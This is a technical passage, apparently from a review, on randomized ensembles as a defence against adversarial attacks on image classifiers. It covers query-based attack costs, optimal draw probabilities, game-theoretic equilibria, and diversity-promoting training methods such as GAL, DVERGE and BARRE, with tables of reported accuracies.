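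The finding does not transfer directly to randomized ensembles. Fixing the noise changes little in a vote over many noisy copies, but fixing the draw in a randomized ensemble leaves a single classifier. If each of two classifiers can be fooled but no perturbation fools both, an attacker who knows which one is fixed always succeeds. If one of the two is instead drawn with equal probability on each try, the attacker's first try fails 50% of the time, but the chance that every try fails drops to 25% over two tries and 0.1% over ten. In this example, randomizing helps against an attacker with full knowledge only when the attacker has few tries.

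Running every classifier and taking a majority vote also prevents an attacker from gaining by repeating the same input. If a perturbation fools one of five classifiers, and one is drawn uniformly at random for each try, the attacker has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A vote of all five is right every time. However, voting takes five times as much computation, and the attacker can look for a different perturbation that fools three of the five.

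Kassis and colleagues recommend using DiffPure with a majority vote over repeated draws. Against a standard attack with corrected gradients, accuracy was 17.19% when one misclassification in ten draws counted as a failure, and 39.45% when the system took the majority of ten draws. The second figure is for a single vote, and if the system draws new noise for each vote, an attacker can still resubmit the same input until a vote fails.

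### The cost of searching by query

The main argument for randomness is that it hinders an attacker who has to find a perturbation by querying the system. Many such attacks make a small change to the input and check whether the correct label's score falls. If the queries before and after the change reach different classifiers, the difference in score may have little to do with the change. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) makes this argument, with theory and experiments, for a single model with Gaussian noise added to each query.

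In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues gave attackers 1,000 queries per image against a CIFAR-10 network that returns a probability for each label. The table shows how often Square Attack, a random search that alters square patches of the image, succeeded under two norms.

| Defence | l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.38% | 87.76% |
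| Random noise on the input | 80.52% | 24.92% |
| Random noise on the output scores | 64.09% | 20.98% |
| Random scaling of the output scores | 47.31% | 12.76% |
| Gradient confusion (no randomness) | 30.71% | 4.15% |

All three random defences made the search harder, but the deterministic one was more effective. It adjusts the returned probabilities so that the attacker's gradient estimate points in a misleading direction, without changing the top label. Javeri and colleagues point out that attackers can overcome random noise by averaging the results of repeated queries or making more queries.

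An attacker who sees only labels faces a similar problem. One such attack, HopSkipJump, finds the decision boundary by binary search and then estimates its direction from random queries nearby. One wrong answer can send the binary search to the wrong place. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) randomly changed 5% of a digit classifier's answers, and the median perturbation that HopSkipJump needed grew from 0.006 to 0.022.

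PopSkipJump, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' own attack, estimates how random the answers are and adjusts the number of queries to match. It still needed only 0.006 with 10% of the answers changed. By their formula, near a sharp boundary where each answer is wrong with probability ε, the number of queries needed to estimate the direction rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². That is 1.2 times as many queries at an error rate of 5%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. At high noise levels an attack may take a million queries. They conclude that the random defences they tested add almost no robustness against such attacks, but a system that limits or charges for queries could still benefit.

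PopSkipJump also aims for a higher success rate than a persistent attacker needs. It searches for the point where the correct label and a wrong one are equally likely, but an attacker with ten submissions could use a perturbation that works 20% of the time.

### RESSAP

Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues designed their defence, RESSAP, to raise the number of queries an attacker needs. The attacker starts with an input that the system correctly labels malicious and tries to find a version that the system labels benign. The attacker can make unlimited queries but prefers to make fewer because each one may cost money or risk detection.

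The test version draws about three of its ten classifiers at random for each query and adds up their probabilities. The baseline is a support vector machine, a standard single classifier.

| System | Accuracy on unaltered data | Attack success | Cases needing more queries than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94.2% | 100% | – |
| RESSAP without the random draw | 96.5% | 35.63% | 65.50% |
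| Full RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.49% | 78.08% |

The random draw accounts for only about 3 of the 67.5 points by which attack success falls. It has a larger effect on query counts, but the last column shows only how often the attack needed more queries, not how many more. Some of the increase may also come from the attack's binary search, which has the same weakness as HopSkipJump's.

The result also comes from only 600 ten-feature synthetic examples, each labelled by whether its distance from the origin is above the median. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues tried one attack and acknowledge that they have not yet used real data or compared RESSAP with other robust designs.

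A high query count is also a poor guide to how often the attack succeeds once the attacker has a usable input. Suppose the input fools four of the ten classifiers, and the system takes a majority vote of three drawn at random for each submission. The vote is wrong a third of the time, so at least one of ten submissions succeeds with probability 98%. A majority vote of all ten would be right every time, because the other six classifiers are not fooled.

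### What a tester should add

When attackers can query a system repeatedly, the standard test procedure also needs to cover the attack's success rate after k tries, the rule for redrawing the classifier, and what happens after a failed attempt.

The right k depends on the system. Kassis and colleagues contrast a login page, which might block a user after about ten attempts, with spam and phishing filters, where an attacker can retry without limit. Reporting results for several values of k lets readers choose the one that fits their system. For a finite pool with fresh draws, the tester can calculate s for each input, apply the formula and average the results.

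With continuous randomness, one draw per input is not enough. It estimates p, the chance of surviving one try, but the tester needs pᵏ, the chance of surviving k tries. Wang, Fu and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of pᵏ requires at least k draws per input. If c of N draws are correct, the estimate is the fraction of all possible groups of k draws in which every draw is correct. With 18 of 20 correct and k = 10, this gives 24%, while raising 0.9 to the tenth power gives 35%.

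The search itself can go wrong if it relies on single draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that AutoAttack's code accepts a perturbation after one wrong answer, even if most draws would have been right. The paper instead evaluates each candidate perturbation 20 times and keeps the one that gives the lowest accuracy. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) also found single-draw results highly unstable, and reports results from 50 draws alongside them.

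The choice of attack depends on when the defense draws a new classifier from the ensemble. If it draws one for each query, the tester should repeat the best single perturbation. If it draws one for each session or device, the tester should try a sequence of different perturbations and state how easily an attacker can start a new session.

Detection can matter more than any limit on tries. Suppose the system detects each failed attempt with probability c and then blocks the attacker for good. An attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

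s / (s + (1 − s)c).

If each attempt succeeds with probability s = 0.2, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being detected is 71% if the system detects one failure in ten, 33% if it detects half, and 20% if it detects all of them. If each failure costs the attacker money instead of risking detection, the attacker can expect an average of four failures before the first success, so the attack is profitable only if a success is worth more than four times the cost of a failure.

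Disagreement between draws is one possible sign of an attack. Addepalli and colleagues reject an input when too few of 100 draws agree on the most common label. A pool could do the same by running all its classifiers, but it would lose the saving in computation and would also reject some ordinary inputs that are hard to classify. Addepalli and colleagues warn that frequent rejections can be dangerous, for example in a self-driving car at high speed, when the driver may not be able to take over in time.

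## Setting the draw probabilities

A defender with a pool of trained models must decide how often to use each one. Drawing them with equal probability, the obvious default, can make the system less accurate under attack than its best model alone. In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag work out when a random draw helps and how to find the best probabilities. They report adversarial risk, which is the expected error rate under the most damaging attack, so a risk of 0.45 corresponds to an expected accuracy of 55%.

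### Risk as a function of the draw

On each input, the attacker picks the perturbation that fools models with the largest total draw probability. The risk is the average of these maxima over all inputs:

R(p₁, …, pₙ) = average over inputs of max over v of [ p₁E₁(v) + … + pₙEₙ(v) ],

where Eᵢ(v) is 1 if perturbation v makes model i wrong and 0 otherwise.

For a fixed perturbation, the sum is linear in the draw probabilities. The maximum of several linear functions is convex and piecewise linear, and averaging over inputs preserves both properties. The result holds for any model and any closed and bounded set of perturbations.

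Because the risk is convex in the draw probabilities, good probabilities are fairly easy to find once the attacks are known. If no small change to the probabilities lowers the risk, they are the best choice. Convexity also means that the ensemble's risk never exceeds the average of the models' own risks, weighted by the draw probabilities.

### When two models beat one

With two models, every input belongs to one of five groups. Let D be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either model but never both at once, and B the share on which one perturbation fools both. Let O₁ be the share on which the attacker can fool only model 1, and O₂ the share on which it can fool only model 2. On the remaining inputs it can fool neither. If the system draws model 1 with probability p, its risk is

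R(p) = D · max(p, 1 − p) + B + O₁ · p + O₂ · (1 − p).

The models' own risks are R₁ = D + B + O₁ and R₂ = D + B + O₂. As p increases, the risk changes at the rate R₁ − R₂ − D below one half and R₁ − R₂ + D above it. It therefore falls and then rises, with its lowest point at one half, exactly when

D > |R₁ − R₂|.

In that case, drawing each model with probability 1/2 gives a risk of (R₁ + R₂ − D)/2. If the condition fails, no choice of probabilities gives a lower risk than using the better model alone.

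Suppose the two models have risks of 0.50 and 0.55, and D is 0.15. The condition holds because 0.15 is greater than 0.05, and the best draw has a risk of (0.50 + 0.55 − 0.15)/2 = 0.45.

| Probability of drawing model 1 | Risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 75% | 0.475 |
| 90% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

The better model gets no extra weight because, on the inputs in D, the attacker targets whichever model the system draws more often. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from model 2 to model 1 adds 1.5 points of error on D and removes only 0.5 points elsewhere. If D contained only 4% of inputs, the half-and-half draw would have a risk of 0.505, and the defender should always use model 1.

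Dbouk and Shanbhag note that Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, reached a similar conclusion for a different problem, in which the attacker tries to reverse-engineer the defender's classifier by querying it. With two models, the defender should either draw uniformly or not randomize at all.

A defender with two models therefore needs to measure only the risk of each model alone and the risk of the half-and-half draw. The accuracy of these measurements depends on the attack used. An attack that misses perturbations that fool both models makes D look too large. If the true D is 0.04 but a weak attack yields an estimate of 0.15, the defender will choose the half-and-half draw expecting a risk of 0.45, when the actual risk is 0.505.

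### Three or more models

For three models, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that one of ten sets of draw probabilities is always optimal. The ten sets are each model alone, each pair with equal probability, all three with equal probability, and any one model half the time with the other two a quarter of the time each.

Sometimes the last kind is the only optimal draw. One example has three models and two images. On the first image, one perturbation fools models 1 and 2, and another fools only model 3. On the second image, one perturbation fools only model 1, another fools only model 2, and none fools model 3.

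| Draw probabilities of models 1, 2, 3 | Error, first image | Error, second image | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.375 |

Models 1 and 2 each fail on both images when attacked alone. They still improve the pool because the attacker cannot fool either of them and model 3 at the same time.

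The number of candidate draws grows too quickly to list them all for larger pools, but the models' own risks limit what any draw can achieve. If the risks in increasing order are R₁ to Rₙ, every draw satisfies

min over k of (Rₖ/k) ≤ R(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ Rₙ.

For risks of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the ratios are 0.4/1 = 0.4, 0.5/2 = 0.25 and 0.6/3 = 0.2. The pool's risk is therefore between 0.2 and 0.6, so its accuracy is between 40% and 80%.

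The lower bound follows from an attack that fools the most frequently drawn model it can on each input. If k models have draw probabilities above some level t, the largest of their risks is at least Rₖ, because they cannot all be among the k − 1 least risky models. The attack therefore causes an error with probability above t on at least a share Rₖ of inputs. If L is the lowest of the ratios, Rₖ is at least k · L. Integrating k · L over t from 0 to 1 gives L times the sum of the draw probabilities, which equals L because the probabilities sum to 1. Dbouk and Shanbhag reach the same bound with a longer proof.

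Three models with these risks reach an ensemble risk of 0.2 if no perturbation fools two of them and their weaknesses are nested. The attacker can then fool any one of the three on 40% of inputs, model 2 or model 3 on another 10%, and only model 3 on a further 10%. If each model is equally likely to be drawn, an attack on any of these inputs succeeds a third of the time, so the risk is 0.6/3 = 0.2. Real pools usually have a higher risk because some perturbations fool several models.

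The upper bound guarantees that a random draw is never worse than the worst model in the pool, but averaging ensembles have no such guarantee. Suppose there are two inputs and two models. On the first input, model 1 always gives the correct label a score of 1, but the attacker can push model 2's score to −20. On the second input, the models' roles are reversed. Each model alone has a risk of 0.5, and so does any random draw. The averaged score is negative on both inputs, so the averaging ensemble has a risk of 1.

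Dbouk and Shanbhag also use the lower bound to recommend, as a rule of thumb, that model m + 1 have a risk of at most (1 + 1/m) times that of model m. If the first model has a risk of 0.4, the second model's risk should be at most 0.8. This limit is a strict requirement for the second model, because above it the first model alone always beats a random draw between the two.

### An algorithm for the best draw

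For larger pools, Dbouk and Shanbhag use a subgradient method, which follows the slope of the piecewise linear risk downhill:

1. Start with equal draw probabilities.
2. Attack every training input, looking for the most damaging perturbation at the current probabilities.
3. For each model, calculate gᵢ, the share of inputs on which these perturbations fool it.
4. In round t, subtract (a/t) · gᵢ from each probability, where a is the initial step size.
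5. Replace the result with the nearest set of valid probabilities.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, and keep the probabilities that gave the lowest risk.

If the perturbations stay the same, the pool's error is a linear function of the draw probabilities, with the error rates gᵢ as its slope. The attacker may find better perturbations when the probabilities change, so this linear function never overstates the true risk.

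In the two-model example, let B be 0.30, O₁ 0.05 and O₂ 0.10, which gives the same risks of 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose the method has reached draw probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The attacker targets model 1 on the inputs in D, and so fools model 1 on 50% of inputs and model 2 on 40%. The risk is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.48. A step of size 1 gives 0.3 and −0.2, and the nearest valid probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, which lower the risk to 0.475.

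Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the risk converges to the optimum if the attack in step 2 is perfect. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks very slowly, roughly as one over the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* had already presented a similar method with a constant step size and a more useful guarantee. With n models, T rounds and the 0-1 loss, the best draw found has a risk within

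2δ + 2√n/√T

of the optimum. Here δ is the largest error that an imperfect attack makes in any model's error rate. With five models and a perfect attack, 8,000 rounds are enough to get within 5 percentage points. The method may converge much faster in practice, but every round attacks the whole training set. The term 2δ doesn't shrink with more rounds, so a longer search cannot make up for a weak attack.

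A linear program can reduce the number of attacks. The defender records which models each perturbation fools and uses the program to find the draw probabilities with the lowest risk against all the perturbations found so far. The defender then attacks the ensemble with those probabilities, adds the new perturbations to the record and solves the program again. With a perfect attack, the process ends at the best probabilities, because there are only finitely many combinations of models to fool.

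The choice of draw probabilities made a modest difference in Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests on pools trained with MRBoost, a method designed for averaging ensembles. The table gives accuracy under their ARC attack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The third column gives the accuracy of the first model in each pool on its own.

| Pool | Data set | First model alone | Equal draw | Draw found by the algorithm |
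|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MobileNetV1 | CIFAR-10 | 46.22% | 48.05% | 48.91% |
| 5 MobileNetV1 | CIFAR-100 | 23.45% | 24.76% | 25.95% |
| 4 ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 48.72% | 51.82% | 51.82% |
| 4 ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 24.15% | 24.04% | 25.65% |

For the MobileNetV1 pool on CIFAR-10, the algorithm stopped using the fifth model and drew the other four with equal probability. For the ResNet-18 pool on CIFAR-100, drawing the models with equal probability was slightly worse than using the first model alone, but the algorithm's draw was 1.5 points better.

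### What the theory says about BAT

With two models, a uniquely best set of draw probabilities must either weight the models equally or always use the same one. Dbouk and Shanbhag use this result to explain the failure of boosted adversarial training (BAT), whose best probabilities were supposedly 0.9 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. Those figures come from their own 2022 replication. Pinot and colleagues reported their main results for probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which cannot be a unique optimum either.

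Testers can check an attack by plotting measured accuracy against the draw probability. For any two models and any test set, the graph of true accuracy is two straight lines that meet at one half. If measured accuracy has a single peak elsewhere between 0 and 1, the attack must be missing damaging perturbations.

BAT's second model always fails under direct attack, so its risk is 1. If the first model's risk is 0.54, the difference is 0.46, and a random draw helps only if D is greater than 0.46. D cannot exceed 0.54, the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool the first model. A random draw therefore helps only if, on at least 85% of those inputs, no single perturbation fools both models.

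The 2023 paper also says that BAT violates a necessary condition on pool size. If every model except the first has a risk of 1, the lower bound becomes the smaller of R₁ and 1/n. A pool can then beat its first model only if it contains at least 1/R₁ models. But Pinot and colleagues report that their best first model had 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, so its risk was 0.54. Since 1/0.54 is about 1.85, BAT's two models meet the condition.

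The criticism does fit some of the BAT pools in the 2022 replication. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity budget.

| First model | Accuracy alone | Risk | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 0.543 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 0.510 | 2 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 0.508 | 2 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 0.483 | 3 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 0.481 | 3 |

Two models are enough for seven of the 16 pools in the replication and too few for the other nine. Some of these cases are close. A stronger attack that lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by two points would reduce the required number to two.

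The same lower bound supports a stronger objection to the 55% accuracy that Pinot and colleagues reported. If the two models have risks of 0.54 and 1, no choice of draw probabilities gives a risk below 0.5, so accuracy cannot exceed 50%. That makes 55% impossible if their second model always failed under direct attack, as Dbouk and Shanbhag say of BAT. When the second model always fails, accuracy is at most 50% or the first model's own accuracy, whichever is higher. In 12 of the 16 pools, the accuracy measured with the expected-loss attack is above this limit.

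### The matching penny gap

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) extends the condition for two models to any set of models, including infinite sets. The extended condition uses the "matching penny gap", named after a game in which two players each show a coin and one wins if the coins match. A player whose choice is predictable loses every time, so the best strategy is to choose at random.

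For a finite pool and one input, the gap is the total draw probability of all the models the attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest total it can fool with a single perturbation. If the attacker can fool each of three equally likely models, but at most two at once, the gap is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Averaging over inputs gives

pool's risk = weighted average of the models' risks − average gap.

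A random draw therefore beats the best single model exactly when the average gap exceeds the difference between the weighted average risk and the best model's risk. In the example with risks of 0.50 and 0.55, the average risk under an equal draw is 0.525. The gap is 1/2 on 15% of inputs and zero elsewhere, so the average gap is 0.075 and the pool's risk is 0.45. If all the models have the same risk, the draw helps whenever the average gap is above zero.

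### Equilibria over all classifiers

These results concern existing models. A more general question is whether a defender who could choose any classifier would still want to randomize.

Pinot and colleagues study the game between defender and attacker for two labels, where the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs. They prove that the game has no pure equilibrium, meaning no pair of a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attack in which each is the best reply to the other. Suppose a classifier labels everything to the right of a line positive, and inputs of both labels occur everywhere. The attacker takes the positive inputs that lie just to the right of the line and moves them to the left, where the classifier gets them wrong. It leaves the nearby negative inputs on the right alone, because the classifier already gets them wrong and moving them would incur the penalty.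 The strip just to the right of the line now contains only negative inputs, so the defender should label it negative. That shifts the boundary to the right, and the old attack is no longer the best one.

Without the penalty, a pure equilibrium can exist. Pinot and colleagues give an example in which the inputs for the two labels follow overlapping bell curves. The attacker moves every input as far as it can toward the boundary between the labels, and the defender's best reply is to leave the boundary where it is. They consider this case pathological because the attacker alters inputs even when this achieves nothing.

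Their theorem that some random mixture beats any deterministic classifier also depends on the penalty. Suppose the attacker gains 1 for each error and loses λ for each altered input. The theorem covers mixtures that use the original classifier with a probability above both λ and 1 − λ. If λ is 0.1, the original classifier must answer more than 90% of queries, and the proof guarantees an improvement of less than 0.1. Both the second classifier's share and the guaranteed improvement shrink to zero as λ does. The theorem therefore gives some reason to use a lopsided draw when altering inputs is penalized, but the PGD tests of BAT did not include such a penalty.

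*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* removes the penalty and lets both sides randomize. It extends the minimax theorem for finite games to infinite sets of classifiers. If the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition, the duality gap is zero, meaning that the lowest risk the defender can guarantee equals the highest risk the attacker can force without knowing the defender's choice. The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but with infinitely many classifiers the defender may only be able to get arbitrarily close to the optimal risk.

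A zero duality gap doesn't mean that the defender has to randomize. In the paper's example, the data lie on a line, with half of them negative points at 0 and the other half positive points at −1 and 1. One classifier answers "positive" only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. A fair coin flip between the two lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75, but a single classifier that always answers "negative" has a risk of 0.5, because it is wrong only on the positive points.

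### Why two labels don't require randomness

In unrestricted problems with two labels, some deterministic classifier is always at least as good as any randomized ensemble. A randomized ensemble outputs "positive" on input x with some probability h(x). Each threshold t between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic classifier that outputs "positive" when h(x) is greater than t.

For a positive input, the attacker chooses the perturbation that minimizes h. If that minimum is 0.3, the randomized ensemble errs 70% of the time. The attacker can also fool the threshold classifier whenever t is at least 0.3, which is 70% of all thresholds. For a negative input, the attacker maximizes h, and the ensemble's error rate again equals the share of thresholds at which the classifier can be fooled. The ensemble's risk is therefore the average risk of the threshold classifiers, so at least one of them has a risk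 no higher than the ensemble's.

For a finite pool, each threshold classifier is a weighted vote. It runs every model and predicts "positive" if the models that predict "positive" have a total draw probability above t. In the example with points on a line, a threshold of one half or more requires both classifiers to predict "positive", which never happens, so the vote always predicts "negative" and has a risk of 0.5. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers that add random noise to the input, where the deterministic replacement is a slight generalization of randomized smoothing.

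A vote takes more computation than a random draw. The defender may also be limited to one type of model, such as linear classifiers, and a vote of linear classifiers is usually not linear.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that randomizing adds nothing if the set of available classifiers is closed under unions and intersections. A set is closed in this way if, for any two classifiers in it, it also contains the one that answers "positive" when either does and the one that answers "positive" only when both do. Rules of the form "positive if x is greater than c" make up such a set, because combining two of them gives another rule of the same form. Linear classifiers in two dimensions do not, because the union of two half-planes is usually not a half-plane.

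The threshold argument fails when the attacker is penalized for altering inputs, so it doesn't contradict the theorem by Pinot and colleagues. Suppose the attacker gains 1 for causing an error and loses 0.5 for altering an input, and the best perturbation fools a randomized ensemble half the time. The attacker's average net gain is then zero. The same perturbation fools half of the threshold classifiers every time. The attacker nets 0.5 against each of those and leaves inputs to the others unaltered, so its average net gain is 0.25. With the penalty, the attacker does worse when it can't tell whether a perturbation will work, which gives the defender a reason to randomize.

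### Three labels can require it

With three or more labels, a single threshold no longer describes the classifier's choice. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, give an example with three equally likely points at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with its own label. The attacker may move each point by up to 1 in combined horizontal and vertical distance, so it can move all three to (0, 0). Their classifier chooses at random among the labels whose points could have been moved to the location it sees. At (0, 0) it is right a third of the time, so its risk is 2/3.

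Kim and Kwon state that any optimal classifier must give each label a probability of 1/3 at (0, 0). But a classifier that always returns the first label is wrong on only two of the three points, whatever the attacker does, so its risk is also 2/3. The example therefore doesn't show that the defender needs to randomize.

Suppose three equally likely points are at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1.8, and an attacker can move each point by a straight-line distance of up to 1. The attacker can move any two of the points to the same place, but not all three.

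A deterministic classifier has to choose one label at each place in a shared region, so at most one of the three points is safe from every attack, and the classifier's risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that flips a fair coin between the two possible labels in each shared region, and gives the only possible label elsewhere, has a risk of 1/2. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can move each point to one of its two shared regions at random, always using the same place within a region, which makes the two possible labels there equally likely.

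Two deterministic classifiers are enough to achieve this. In the regions shared by points 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 1, one classifier returns labels 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and the other returns 2, 3 and 1. The attacker can fool either classifier on every point, so each has a risk of 1 under attack. But no single perturbation fools both, so D is 1 and the half-and-half draw has a risk of (1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 1/2. The best possible deterministic classifier has a risk of 2/3.

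This kind of example requires an attacker who can make inputs with different labels identical. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* notes that an optimal deterministic classifier always exists if the classes are far enough apart. Most photographs probably meet this condition at the usual attack budgets, since people can still recognize them after an attack. Drawing at random between trained networks can still help, because those networks fall well short of the best possible classifier.

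## Building a pool that fails in different places

The models in the pool limit how far good draw probabilities can lower its risk. A designer can lower the risk further by making each model harder to fool, or by making it harder for one perturbation to fool several models at once.

In theory, a pool could be robust just because its models fail on different perturbations. If an attacker could fool each of eight models on every image, but never two with the same perturbation, the pool would keep 87.5% accuracy even though each model alone would have 0%. Pooling robust models that all fail on the same perturbations adds nothing, since eight copies of one robust model are as accurate under attack as that model alone. In practice, methods that only make the models fail differently have done badly against strong attacks, and the best pools consist of adversarially trained models.

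### Pushing gradients apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, reasoned that a perturbation is more likely to fool two models if it raises the loss of both. They compare the models' loss gradients using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Their gradient alignment loss is

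GAL = log Σ exp( cos(∇Lₐ, ∇L_b) ),

summed over all pairs of models a and b. It is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine of any pair. Training minimizes the models' average cross-entropy plus λ times this loss, where a larger λ separates the gradients more but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

Geometry limits how far apart several gradients can point. If n gradients all have length 1, the squared length of their sum is n plus twice the sum of the pairwise cosines. This can't be negative, so at least one pair has a cosine of −1/(n − 1) or more. Two gradients can point in opposite directions, but the closest pair is at most 120 degrees apart among three gradients and at most about 98 degrees apart among eight.

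Kariyappa and Qureshi designed GAL for averaging ensembles and for attackers who cannot see the models. In their tests, the attacker trained five networks and used them to make perturbations for a separate ensemble of five. With ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity budget of 0.03, the most successful attack left an ordinary ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and a GAL ensemble with 50.0%. GAL reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

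A gradient describes the loss only near the current input, so models whose gradients point in different directions can still share weaknesses. *What's in the box?!* trained three models with only a penalty on the angles between their gradients to separate them. Early in training, perturbations made on one model left the others with 30–40% accuracy. By the end, this had fallen to 21%, even though the angles had kept growing.

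### Disagreeing about the wrong answer

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) separates the models' outputs instead. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) wanted all the networks to give the correct label the highest probability but divide the rest differently. They remove the correct label's probability from each network's output, rescale the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1, and measure diversity as the squared volume that these vectors span. For two networks, this is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between the vectors. If one network gives the wrong labels "dog" and "truck" probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, and the other gives them 0.02 and 0.08, the diversity is 0.78.

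Training rewards the logarithm of this diversity and the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high when the prediction is spread over many labels. Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term, the diversity term has no effect on the best outputs, because each network would give the correct label a probability of 1 and leave no probability to divide among the other labels.

This kind of diversity helps an averaging ensemble much more than a randomized one. Suppose an attack lowers the correct label's probability to 0.4 in each of three networks, and each network gives the remaining 0.6 to a different wrong label. The averaged probabilities are 0.4 for the correct label and 0.2 for each wrong one, so the averaging ensemble is right. A randomized ensemble is wrong every time, because every network it could choose returns a wrong label.

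### Separating fragile features

*DVERGE* (2020) introduced a method that targets the features a network uses. It takes two images, for example a dog and a cat, and alters the dog image within a small limit until one layer of model A responds much as it does to the cat image. A person still sees a dog, so the alteration must contain the fragile features that model A associates with cats. The method then trains the other models to label the altered image "dog".

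The original loss also had a term for classifying ordinary images. As *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) explains, DVERGE drops that term in practice and trains each model i on

Σ over j ≠ i of cross-entropy(model i's answer to an image altered for model j, correct label),

choosing the images and the layer at random. The sum leaves out images altered for model i itself, so nothing in the loss teaches a model to withstand an attack on its own features. This fits the 2022 test, in which each DVERGE model failed almost completely under direct attack.

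Researchers still use these losses, though not always in the same form. *Two is Better than One* (2025) trains compact ensembles with ADP, GAL and DVERGE, but its version of GAL averages the pairwise cosines and also rewards differences between the models' soft labels. Results for GAL in one paper may therefore not apply to the version in another.

### Starting from robust models

The simplest way to build a pool of robust models is to adversarially train each one independently, from a different random starting point. Any differences in their weaknesses are then due to chance.

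MRBoost, by Zhang and colleagues, uses boosting, which trains models in sequence so that each new one improves the ensemble so far. It aims to increase the correct label's lead over the other labels in the ensemble's averaged scores. A model that is weak on its own can still improve that average, but in a randomized ensemble it answers its share of queries alone. The fifth MobileNetV1 in an MRBoost pool had 33.40% accuracy under attack, compared with 46.22% for the first, which explains why the best draw left it out.

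Dbouk and Shanbhag designed BARRE, a boosting algorithm for robust randomized ensembles, specifically for a random draw. It works as follows:

1. Train the first model with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Copy its weights into a new model, add that model to the pool and set equal draw probabilities.
3. For each batch of training images, attack the whole pool, including the new model. Update only the new model, so that it learns to label the perturbed images correctly.
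4. Every ten epochs, search for better draw probabilities. With up to three models, check the short list of candidates that always contains an optimum. With more, run ten rounds of the subgradient method.
5. After 100 epochs, keep the best version of the new model and repeat from step 2, copying the newest model.

BARRE differs from BAT in that it attacks the new model along with the others, while BAT's second model learned to resist only perturbations aimed at the first. Since BARRE's new model also trains on perturbations that fool the rest of the pool, it should become more likely to classify correctly where they fail.

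For the attack in step 3, BARRE uses PGD on the pool's average and keeps ARC, the stronger attack, only for testing. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared the two attacks by training two pools of two ResNet-20s with the same first model, one pool with each attack. The pool trained with ARC was more accurate on unaltered images and more robust on the training images, but much less robust on test images. They suggest that what a model learns from ARC's perturbations does not generalize well to new images.

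### What BARRE gains

The table gives accuracy under ARC with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The ResNet-20 and MobileNetV1 pools have five models and the ResNet-18 pools have four.

| Network | Data set | One model | Independent training | MRBoost | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 46.66% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | CIFAR-10 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 48.91% | 49.91% |
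| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 51.82% | 52.13% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 17.69% | 19.65% | 21.04% | 21.11% |
| MobileNetV1 | CIFAR-100 | 23.45% | 25.74% | 25.95% | 27.53% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 24.15% | 26.73% | 25.65% | 26.93% |

BARRE had the highest accuracy in every row, but most of its gain over a single model comes from having several robust models. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, independent training accounts for 3.78 points of the 5.36-point gain. BARRE's lead over independent training ranges from 0.20 to 1.79 points, and the smallest differences could be due to chance.

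Dbouk and Shanbhag also attacked each model alone, so it is possible to separate the two ways of improving a pool. The matching penny gap is the pool's accuracy minus the average accuracy of its models alone. These are the figures for the five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with an equal draw:

| Method | Average accuracy of the models alone | Pool's accuracy | Matching penny gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 42.08% | 45.77% | 3.69 points |
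| MRBoost | 39.60% | 46.66% | 7.06 points |
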